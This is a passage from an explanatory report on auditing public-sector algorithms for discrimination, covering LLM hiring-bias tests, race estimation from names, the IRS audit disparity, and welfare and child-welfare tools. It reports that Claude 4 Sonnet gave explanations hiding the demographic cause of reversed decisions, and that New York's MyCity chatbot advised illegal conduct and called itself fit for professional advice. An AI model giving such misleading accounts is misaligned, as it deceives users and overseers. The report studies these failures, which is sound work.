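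Both studies tested DeepSeek models, though possibly different versions. The model in one study favoured women by 2.1 points for interviews, while the model in the other estimated higher salaries for men. Both results could be correct, perhaps because salary estimates reflect what men and women have earned. A city could find no bias against women when it tests a model for choosing whom to interview, and then offer women less pay because it uses the same model to set salaries.

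| Study | Signal changed | Output | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Stated identity or name; age | Hypothetical decisions | For women, non-binary and non-white people; against people over 60 |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Job matches, verdicts, sentences | Against speakers of African American English |
| Rickman | Gender | Summaries of care notes | Gemma understated women's needs; Llama 3 showed no difference |
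| Gao and colleagues | Name | Interview decisions | GPT-3.5 for white people and men; most later models for Black people and women |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, descriptions | Salary estimates | For men |

### How instructions and context change the result

Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in several styles, including an emotional one, a formal list and a version full of typing errors. The biases stayed in the same direction, but the emotional style made them larger and the formal list made them smaller. Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal removed most of the bias, and the new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, which suggested that an agency could greatly reduce bias by adding a similar statement.

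Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated the simple tests and confirmed that instructions against bias worked in them. The instructions became less effective when they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B, an open model, went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

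Asking the three commercial models to reason in writing before deciding removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. When bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 points. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. A city that used such a model for hiring could face Title VII claims from white and male applicants.

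The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. An official reading them one at a time would have seen only ordinary comments about skills and experience. The researchers could see the bias only by comparing the model's responses to the two versions of each résumé.

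Karvonen and Marks had more success when they altered the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to define a direction, *u*. Along that direction they found the midpoint between the two groups, *b*. Whenever the model ran, they replaced each activation *v* with:

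*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

This moves every case to the same neutral point along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The method also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It requires access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a commercial model usually does not have.

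A matched-pair result therefore applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions. If a vendor updates the model, or an agency adds a paragraph about its priorities to the instructions, the agency needs to run the test again. Outside researchers have to guess at an agency's instructions. Even Karvonen and Marks, who aimed for realism, usually left out detailed job descriptions. The agency can use its real instructions and old files, which makes its test more informative than any published one.

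### Can a test change race and nothing else?

Some scholars object that matched-pair tests cannot measure the effect of race, however carefully an evaluator runs them. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made an influential version of the argument in 2019. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A matched pair reveals the effect of race only if the two versions differ in race and in nothing else.
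2. Evaluators cannot change race itself in a file, so they change a signal of it, usually a name. Names also carry information about age, education, income and citizenship. A model that marks down "Lakisha" may be responding to a guess about her parents' income.
3. Evaluators could try to hold those other things fixed. But race is a social category, and part of what it means to be Black in the United States is to have a certain relation to income, neighbourhood, schooling and the police. Removing all of these removes much of what race is.
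4. There is therefore no switch that changes race alone, and the measured gap is not the effect of race.

Evaluators can reduce the practical problem described in the second step. Tamkin and colleagues stated each person's age, so the names could not suggest a different one. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group, which prevents the associations of a few names from determining the result. Using many names does not help if most names in a group suggest the same social class, so evaluators should also ask people what class they associate with each name and match the groups on the answers. Stating race avoids the problem, but real case files may not state it, and Claude 2.0 reacted more strongly to stated race than to names.

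Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and instead signalled race through membership of a college alumni group. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had derived from texts that did not involve these colleges. The models were therefore probably responding to something they associated with race in general. That association could include class, so the experiment does not settle the third step.

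The best reply to the third step is to claim only that the test measures the effect of a signal such as a name, which is the part the agency can control. An agency does not need a theory of race to know that a claimant's name should have no effect on an appeal. If the model infers from the name that a claimant is poor and rules against her for that reason, the ruling is still wrong, and the error will fall mostly on people with names like hers.

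A matched-pair test cannot detect harm from facts that the two versions share. In the earlier example of software that penalised emergency dispatchers for gaps in employment, changing "Emily" to "Greg" would leave the gap in place and the score unchanged. The software would pass the test and still select far fewer women. To find this disparity, an evaluator would need to compare selection rates among real applicants.

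Rickman met the same limit in London. He excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts (in a history of mastectomy, for example), because reversing the person's gender would no longer describe a comparable situation. His test therefore doesn't measure how the models summarise some of the records in which gender matters most. Hofmann and colleagues faced a similar choice with dialect, because matching tweets by meaning isolates grammar and vocabulary but makes the tweets less like what people actually write.

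### New York City's MyCity chatbot

A model can also cause discrimination by giving everyone the same bad advice. In October 2023, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot built on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY revealed that it was telling users that illegal conduct was allowed. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it told users that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal in the city except in rare circumstances. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that it also wrongly suggested an employer could fire workers for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks.

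A matched-pair test that changed the user's name might have found nothing wrong, because a landlord named Greg and one named Jamal could have received the same unlawful answer. The people at risk were tenants and workers who never used the chatbot. To find this fault, the city would have needed to ask legal questions with known answers, including some about each characteristic that local law protects, and to repeat each question several times and in different words. When The Markup's reporters repeated a reader's question about withholding rent, they got two answers that differed sharply from the one the reader had received.

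Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. New York City officials acknowledged in *Community Equity Priority Data Profiles* (2025) that the chatbot had given inaccurate information about housing and workers' rights. The admission appeared under a goal of removing biased computer processes from city government.

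Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and, while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, said that cutting it could save money. He said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). This was nearly two years after the first report that it gave unlawful advice.

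## Measuring disparities without data on race

Unlike a matched-pair test, a comparison of how often a deployed system flags or rejects real people from different groups requires data on each person's group, which many agencies lack. These agencies can estimate race from names and addresses. Researchers used this method to show that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. But the method can hide or exaggerate a disparity, and it does not work for disability or religion.

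### Why agencies lack the data

Many forms don't include a question about race. The IRS collects no information on race, which affects research on tax benefits as well as audits. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) notes that the missing data made it hard to measure racial differences in who benefits from the mortgage interest deduction.

The law sometimes restricts asking people about protected characteristics. Federal credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants for non-mortgage loans about race, although most mortgage lenders must ask. The ADA usually bars employers from asking applicants about disability before making a job offer.

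Some people also decline to state their race. North Carolina required voters to do so when they registered until 1993, and the question has been optional since. Missing answers distort estimates most when the people who skip the question differ from those who answer it. If claimants who distrust a benefits office leave the question blank and have more trouble with its paperwork, the office's records will understate how often its software flags their racial group.

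### The dispute over collecting it

Supporters of collecting data on race argue that an agency has to detect a disparity before it can correct it, and that leaving race off a form does not stop a model from using proxies for it. Opponents fear that officials could misuse the records. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it plan their removal from the West Coast. An agency can store answers about race apart from its case files and let only evaluators link the two, but a later administration could change that rule.

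The EEOC has had a similar dispute over workforce data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have reported each year how many men, women and members of each racial group they employ in ten broad job categories, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The EEOC used the reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026).

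In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end EEO reporting. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that some companies had misused the data, for example by paying managers to meet diversity targets. The EEOC (2026) also put the cost to employers at almost $275 million a year. *The EEOC Moves to End EEO Reporting*, a law firm's summary, gives the agency's count of about 110,000 employers, 6,000 unions and 17,000 public bodies that would save money, which makes the average cost about $2,000 each.

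Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the reports helped the agency decide quickly which employers to focus on. Lucas argues that the EEOC can still subpoena data during an investigation, but by then it has already chosen the employer, and a subpoena produces nothing if the employer kept no records.

The proposal would also end separate reports from state and local governments, public school systems and colleges, along with the related duty to keep records (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*). On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to end the company reports. Public employers will stop reporting as well if the final rule follows the proposal.

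Evaluators of hiring software may lose less than this suggests, because the reports count employees but not rejected applicants and so can't be used to calculate a selection rate. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep demographic records on their selection procedures, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, noted that the July proposal would not change this requirement. The EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines therefore threatens bias evaluation more than the July proposal does.

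### Estimating race from a surname and a neighbourhood

The usual method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, which the Census Bureau publishes for common surnames, and adjusts that share according to where the person lives. For two groups, Black (B) and white (W), a surname *s* and a census tract *g*, Bayes' rule gives:

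P(B | *s*, *g*) = P(B | *s*) × P(*g* | B) / [P(B | *s*) × P(*g* | B) + P(W | *s*) × P(*g* | W)]

Here P(B | *s*) is the share of people with the surname who are Black, and P(*g* | B) is the share of all Black residents of the country who live in that tract. Suppose a surname is evenly split between the two groups, and the tract is home to 0.02% of all Black residents and 0.005% of all white residents. The probability that a person with that surname in that tract is Black is:

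0.5 × 0.0002 / (0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.00005) = 0.8

The tract can have more white than Black residents. In a country with 4 million Black and 20 million white residents, the tract would have 800 Black and 1,000 white residents. The probability is still 80%, because the surname makes the two groups equally likely and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the tract.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. Some evaluators add first names, which are better than surnames at identifying Black Americans.

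### How the estimates hide or exaggerate a disparity

Even correct probabilities can produce a wrong estimate of a disparity. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white claimants. The method correctly gives half of the 2,000 claimants an 80% probability of being Black (the "high" group) and the other half a 20% probability (the "low" group). The office's software flags 180 people in the high group and 120 in the low group.

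Weighting estimates the racial gap by counting each person in the high group as 0.8 of a Black claimant and 0.2 of a white one. This gives flag rates of 16.8% for Black claimants and 13.2% for white claimants, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. Regression instead fits a straight line through the two groups' flag rates and extends it to a 0% and a 100% probability of being Black. This gives flag rates of 10% for people who are certainly white and 20% for people who are certainly Black, a gap of 10 points.

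The table shows four sets of flag rates that would each produce exactly 180 and 120 flags.

| What the flags depend on | High group, Black | High group, white | Low group, Black | Low group, white | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Name and address only | 18% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 3.6 points |
| Both, in the same direction | 19% | 14% | 16% | 11% | 6.8 points |
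| Both, in opposite directions | 17% | 22% | 8% | 13% | 0.4 points |

Weighting understates the gap by almost two thirds if the flags depend only on race, while regression gives an estimate nearly three times the actual gap if the flags depend only on name and address.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that the true gap lies between the two estimates under two conditions. Among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the system must flag Black people at least as often as others. Among people of the same race, it must flag those with a higher estimated probability at least as often as those with a lower one. In the bottom row of the table, the second condition holds but the first fails, because the software flags white claimants more often than Black claimants with the same probability. The true gap is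 then smaller than either estimate.

An evaluator can check these conditions only with a sample of people whose race is known. The sample also shows whether the probabilities are accurate, for example whether 80% of the people given an 80% probability of being Black are Black.

### Where known race can come from

People's own reports of their race are the usual standard, but some people skip the question and others answer differently on different forms. Even in the census, one person often answers for the whole household.

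An agency can avoid asking people their race again by linking its records to others that already include it. Elzayn and colleagues matched tax returns with North Carolina's voter registrations by name and address, and found unique matches for 47%, or about 2.5 million records. Treasury economists did the matching in a restricted system and gave the rest of the team only anonymised results. Registered voters differ from other taxpayers, partly because non-citizens cannot register. The researchers therefore repeated the check after weighting the sample to resemble the national population, and also tried voter records from six other states, with similar results.

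Perceived race is more useful when an official reacts to someone's appearance. California requires police officers to record the race they perceive when they stop someone, without asking the person. An officer who treats a driver worse because he thinks the driver is Black is discriminating even if the driver is not. Perceived race would add little to an evaluation of tax software, because the software has no information about the taxpayer's appearance.

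None of this helps much with disability, because names carry almost no information about it. The Census Bureau publishes disability rates by census tract, but if 20% of a tract's residents are disabled, the method can only give each resident a probability of about 20%. Linking to disability benefit records would identify only the people who receive benefits.

Religion is even harder to estimate. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to compel anyone to disclose their religious beliefs, and the census has no question about religion, so there is no official table of the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to a given religion. Some surnames suggest a religion, but they also suggest ancestry, and an evaluator who relied on them could mistake many Arab American Christians for Muslims. For both characteristics, an agency would probably need a voluntary survey.

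### The IRS audit study

Elzayn and colleagues, including researchers from the IRS and the Treasury, first released their findings in January 2023. They examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. They used each main filer's first name, surname and census block group (an area of about 600 to 3,000 people) to estimate the probability that the filer was Black. The average probability was 12.2%, which matched the Black share of the population.

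The researchers estimated by weighting that the IRS had audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. Regression gave a ratio of 4.7. The true ratio probably lay between the two, because the North Carolina records supported both conditions for treating them as lower and upper limits. Results for other years from 2010 to 2018 were similar.

The IRS audited 3.00% of Black taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes, and 1.04% of other claimants. This difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown, and for 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing up the gap. About a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audited EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers.

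Intentional discrimination is an unlikely explanation, because a program called the Dependent Database automatically selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns and did not use race as an input.

The amount of unpaid tax did not explain the gap either. Ordinary audits reveal underreporting only on the returns the IRS selects, so the researchers used 71,878 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

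The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of EITC returns. They varied the audit objective (the model's target variable), ranking returns by total underreported tax in some simulations and only by the amount of credits wrongly claimed in others.

| How the IRS chooses returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
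| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credits wrongly claimed | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credits wrongly claimed | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The objective matters because the groups tended to make different mistakes. An estimated 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants, and such errors produce large overpayments of credits. The rules on who may claim a child are complicated for unmarried parents, which may explain part of the difference. Claimants with the largest amounts of underreported business income were disproportionately not Black.

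IRS policy prevented the researchers from publishing the real selection formula, so the evidence that the formula's objective caused the gap in audit rates is partly indirect. It is still strong, because a model trained to predict wrongly claimed credits came close to the actual audit rates, and government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people ineligible for credits.

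The objective explains only part of the gap. Perfect knowledge of who had wrongly claimed credits would have reduced it from 2.0 percentage points to 1.1. Unequal prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father, which makes it harder for software to confirm a valid claim.

Targeting total underreporting would also find more unpaid tax. Returns selected by the model that predicted it contained $10,164 of underreported tax on average, compared with $5,952 for the model that predicted wrongly claimed credits. But auditing a return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the same number of audits would cost nearly ten times as much. The change would also reverse the racial gap instead of closing it.

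### What the IRS has changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023. The agency's own research had also found disparities, and according to FedScoop it identified outdated models and limited data on children's residency and relationships as possible causes.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed the response in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It found that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two machine learning models, one of them for detecting false business expenses.

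Cutting the number of audits reduces the harm without making selection more equal. If the IRS audited half as many EITC claimants but chose them the same way, the gap in audit rates would fall from about 2 percentage points to 1, and Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely as others to be audited. TIGTA criticised the IRS for setting no goals for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, using estimated race.

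The IRS's main measure of audit success could also hide the problem. The agency tracks the share of audits that leave a person's tax unchanged, and treats a low share as a sign that it is choosing the right returns. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, found that an audit also counts as a success when the taxpayer never replies and the IRS therefore denies the claim. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it could keep selecting people who are unlikely to reply, whether or not they owe anything. GAO also found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores varied by sex and had not changed since 2001.

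GAO made six recommendations, including a review of the database for demographic bias. It listed all six as open in July 2026, although its latest notes on the IRS's progress were from January 2025. Outside pressure may have slowed change. An advisory subcommittee wrote in the U.S. Treasury's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) that Congress, GAO and TIGTA had themselves pushed for more EITC audits because they were concerned about improper payments.

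In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on people at the two ends of the income scale. Figures by income cannot show whether the racial gap has narrowed. The IRS had promised to publish the results of its trials and expected the first in June 2025, but it does not appear to have done so.

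## Auditing the model together with its human reviewers

In many of the systems described so far, a person reviews the software's output before a decision is made. A call screener can depart from a child welfare score, and a referee must approve a drafted ruling. An evaluation of the software alone can miss discrimination by the people who use it, or report a disparity that those people correct. Studies of public systems suggest that human review sometimes narrows disparities and sometimes creates them, but few agencies keep the records needed to tell which.

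### Three tests of one system

A model test compares the software's scores or flags with the truth about each person. A decision test examines what officials did, and an outcome test examines what happened to people afterwards, such as who lost benefits.

Suppose a benefits office serves two groups of 1,000 claimants. Software flags suspicious claims, and reviewers choose which of the flagged people to investigate. The office tries two software programs, and both correctly flag 50 people in each group.

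| | Program 1, group A | Program 1, group B | Program 2, group A | Program 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Honest people flagged | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Honest people the reviewers clear | 40 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Honest people investigated | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Program 1 is equally accurate for both groups, but reviewers give group A the benefit of the doubt more often, so the office investigates four times as many honest people from group B. Program 2 wrongly flags many more people in group B, but reviewers clear most of them and the final decisions are equal. Program 2 is still worse, because those equal decisions depend on careful reviewers who may leave or have less time next year.

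Equal decisions can also lead to unequal outcomes. If the office sends its letter only in English and stops paying anyone who doesn't answer within ten days, honest people who read English poorly are more likely to lose their benefits.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers with vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform. The audit covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The audit divided the process into seven stages, but the agency had kept useful records of only some of them.

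| Stage | What the auditor could examine |
|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Sector, salary and hours |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | No way to compare analysts |
| 3. The analyst chooses keywords and filters | No record |
| 4. The platform searches and ranks candidates | Nothing about its method |
| 5. The platform returns profiles | Candidates matched, but not those left out |
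| 6. The analyst chooses a shortlist | Who made the shortlist, but not why |
| 7. The employer interviews and decides | Incomplete records of hires |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
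| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women could therefore find work about as often as men and still end up with worse jobs. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points at the same step. Their share did not change significantly in 15 of the 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, but the gap was small among those under 26.

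Over the five years, the overall gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The shortlisting rate for men and women together halved, from about 18% to 9%, but that alone would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points. Women's chances relative to men's seem to have improved, for reasons that aren't clear from the records.

The equal hiring figures come from an outcome test, although Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit firm Eticas, presents them as the result that a model-only audit would have reported. The test was weak because the agency did not systematically learn whom employers hired. Nobody tested the model, because TalentClue's vendor disclosed neither its matching method nor any fairness results. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so the shortlisting gaps could reflect differences in qualifications,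 the platform's search or the analysts' choices.

TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record when they did so, which limited investigation of the filters' effects. People aged 55 and over were absent from the data, although they make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Age filters might explain their absence, but so might a failure to register older people or an error in preparing the dataset.

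The findings for small groups are weaker. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, but the non-binary figure comes from only 285 entries. The agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers, but at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, it would have forwarded only one or two. The paper's figures for candidates from outside the European Union are inconsistent, because its forwarding rate of 0.077% would be less than one person in its sample of 242.

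### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had strong reasons to test welfare software before relying on it. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, which drove many into debt. Its risk model counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

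A court in The Hague had already stopped another system, SyRI, in February 2020 for violating the right to private and family life. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* quotes the court's warning that SyRI could create links based on "a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background".

Amsterdam developed Smart Check to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. An investigation could involve a home visit or demands for bank statements. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the city's code and results to describe what happened.

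The model used 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's nationality, gender or ethnic background. It learned from past investigations of applications that staff had selected. The city then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

The original model was biased against immigrants on some measures and not on others, as the figures for one of the tests show.

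| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

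To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. When the city tested the retrained model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the share of flags that were wrong differed more between groups than before, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

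From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on live applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch citizens were now more likely than non-Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Perhaps the new applicants differed from earlier ones, so weights chosen to balance the old data introduced bias in the new data. Investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were subjective, may also have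 shifted, and every count of wrong flags depended on them.

The city gives a more favourable account of how the pilot ended. On its openresearch.amsterdam project page, it describes the results as positive on the chosen measures and says the decision to end the pilot came from the city council, which shared concerns raised by a body representing welfare recipients. Those concerns may have mattered, but this description of the results is hard to reconcile with the group figures the city gave Lighthouse Reports.

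The pilot also couldn't show how caseworkers would have treated the same applicants, because Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' selection. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have learned whether the model was fairer than they were.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, the software advises workers, and researchers disagree about which makes the other fairer. A Carnegie Mellon team found that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity. The team later received corrected data from the county and repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the share of children whose cases would go to investigation, counting only cases where workers had a choice.

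| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, every high-risk score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, only scores that trigger mandatory investigation | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

On either definition, following the tool automatically would have produced a larger gap than the workers' decisions did. But the workers' gap barely changed after they began using the tool. The correction also reversed the accuracy comparison. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and workers using it for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data which was more accurate.

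Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the tool-alone comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide. They instead compared nearly 80,000 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool. Beforehand, workers investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the reduction was 6.0 points, or about 65% of the gap. This is a smaller improvement than the one the county cites.

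Most of the effect came from the software's default to investigate the highest scores. This default seems to have narrowed the gap mainly by adding investigations of white families whom screeners would previously have dismissed, rather than by reducing investigations of Black families. Across all scores, the gap narrowed sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but the improvement among the highest scores lasted.

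The two teams' results can both be right. If reviewers always followed the software, Black and white families with the same score would be treated alike, so a stronger default narrows the gap between them. But Black families receive high scores more often, so following the software in every case would widen the overall gap. Which comparison matters depends on whether a score of 18 indicates the same danger for a Black child as for a white one. Neither team could establish that, because the model predicts removals from home, which are official decisions rather than direct measures of danger.

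Rittenhouse and colleagues also attempted an outcome test and estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, about half, though the result was only marginally significant. The share of referrals that screeners dismissed but that led to a removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports less encouraging results from an earlier evaluation, in which part of the gain in accuracy faded and the evaluators found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups.

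The way the software combines children's scores adds to the disparity. *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit, found that individual children of different races received most scores at similar rates. But when the software combined those scores into one label per household, it labeled 33% of Black households "high risk", compared with 20% of other households. Family size did not explain the difference.

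### Disability and the Allegheny score

The ACLU also examined three inputs that the 2021 version of the tool drew from county records of mental health and drug treatment. It found that, among people whose inputs were otherwise identical, scores were up to three points higher when the adult accused of neglect had a treatment record. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, which is enough to make investigation the default.

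*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the tool's creators defend data on public benefits, some of which closely track disability, as a way to improve accuracy. The ACLU measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed scores higher than one who was not, and found that retraining the model without the treatment records lowered it by less than 0.01. This undercuts the defence for those records. A model without them might be a less discriminatory alternative, although other inputs, such as eligibility for disability income, could still act as proxies.

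Fortune (2023) reported that a Pittsburgh lawyer complained to the Justice Department in October 2022 on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of child welfare agencies, said that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit over the removal of their child, which alleges that the agency acted because of their disabilities. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the claim is true. The defendants are people, and investigators in the county never see the score, so proving that the score contributed to a removal would require records of how it affected the first decision.

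### Does a human in the loop prevent discrimination?

Federal policy requires human oversight of high-impact AI, and agencies often cite human review as a safeguard. Review fails if people accept the software's output too readily. Ugale (2026) writes in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners under pressure predictably rely too heavily on risk scores and favour familiar kinds of fraud. Michigan's investigators let many mistaken fraud findings through, and doctors at the hospital that chose patients by predicted cost did little to correct the racial bias in the scores.

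Allegheny's screeners did better. De-Arteaga and colleagues' *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) used a software fault that had caused the tool to display wrong scores as a natural experiment. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they seemed equally willing to follow the tool for Black and white children. They did this even though they knew so little about the tool that they made a game of trying to figure it out, as *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports. But screeners who don't know that a score already includes a parent's jail record may count it twice.

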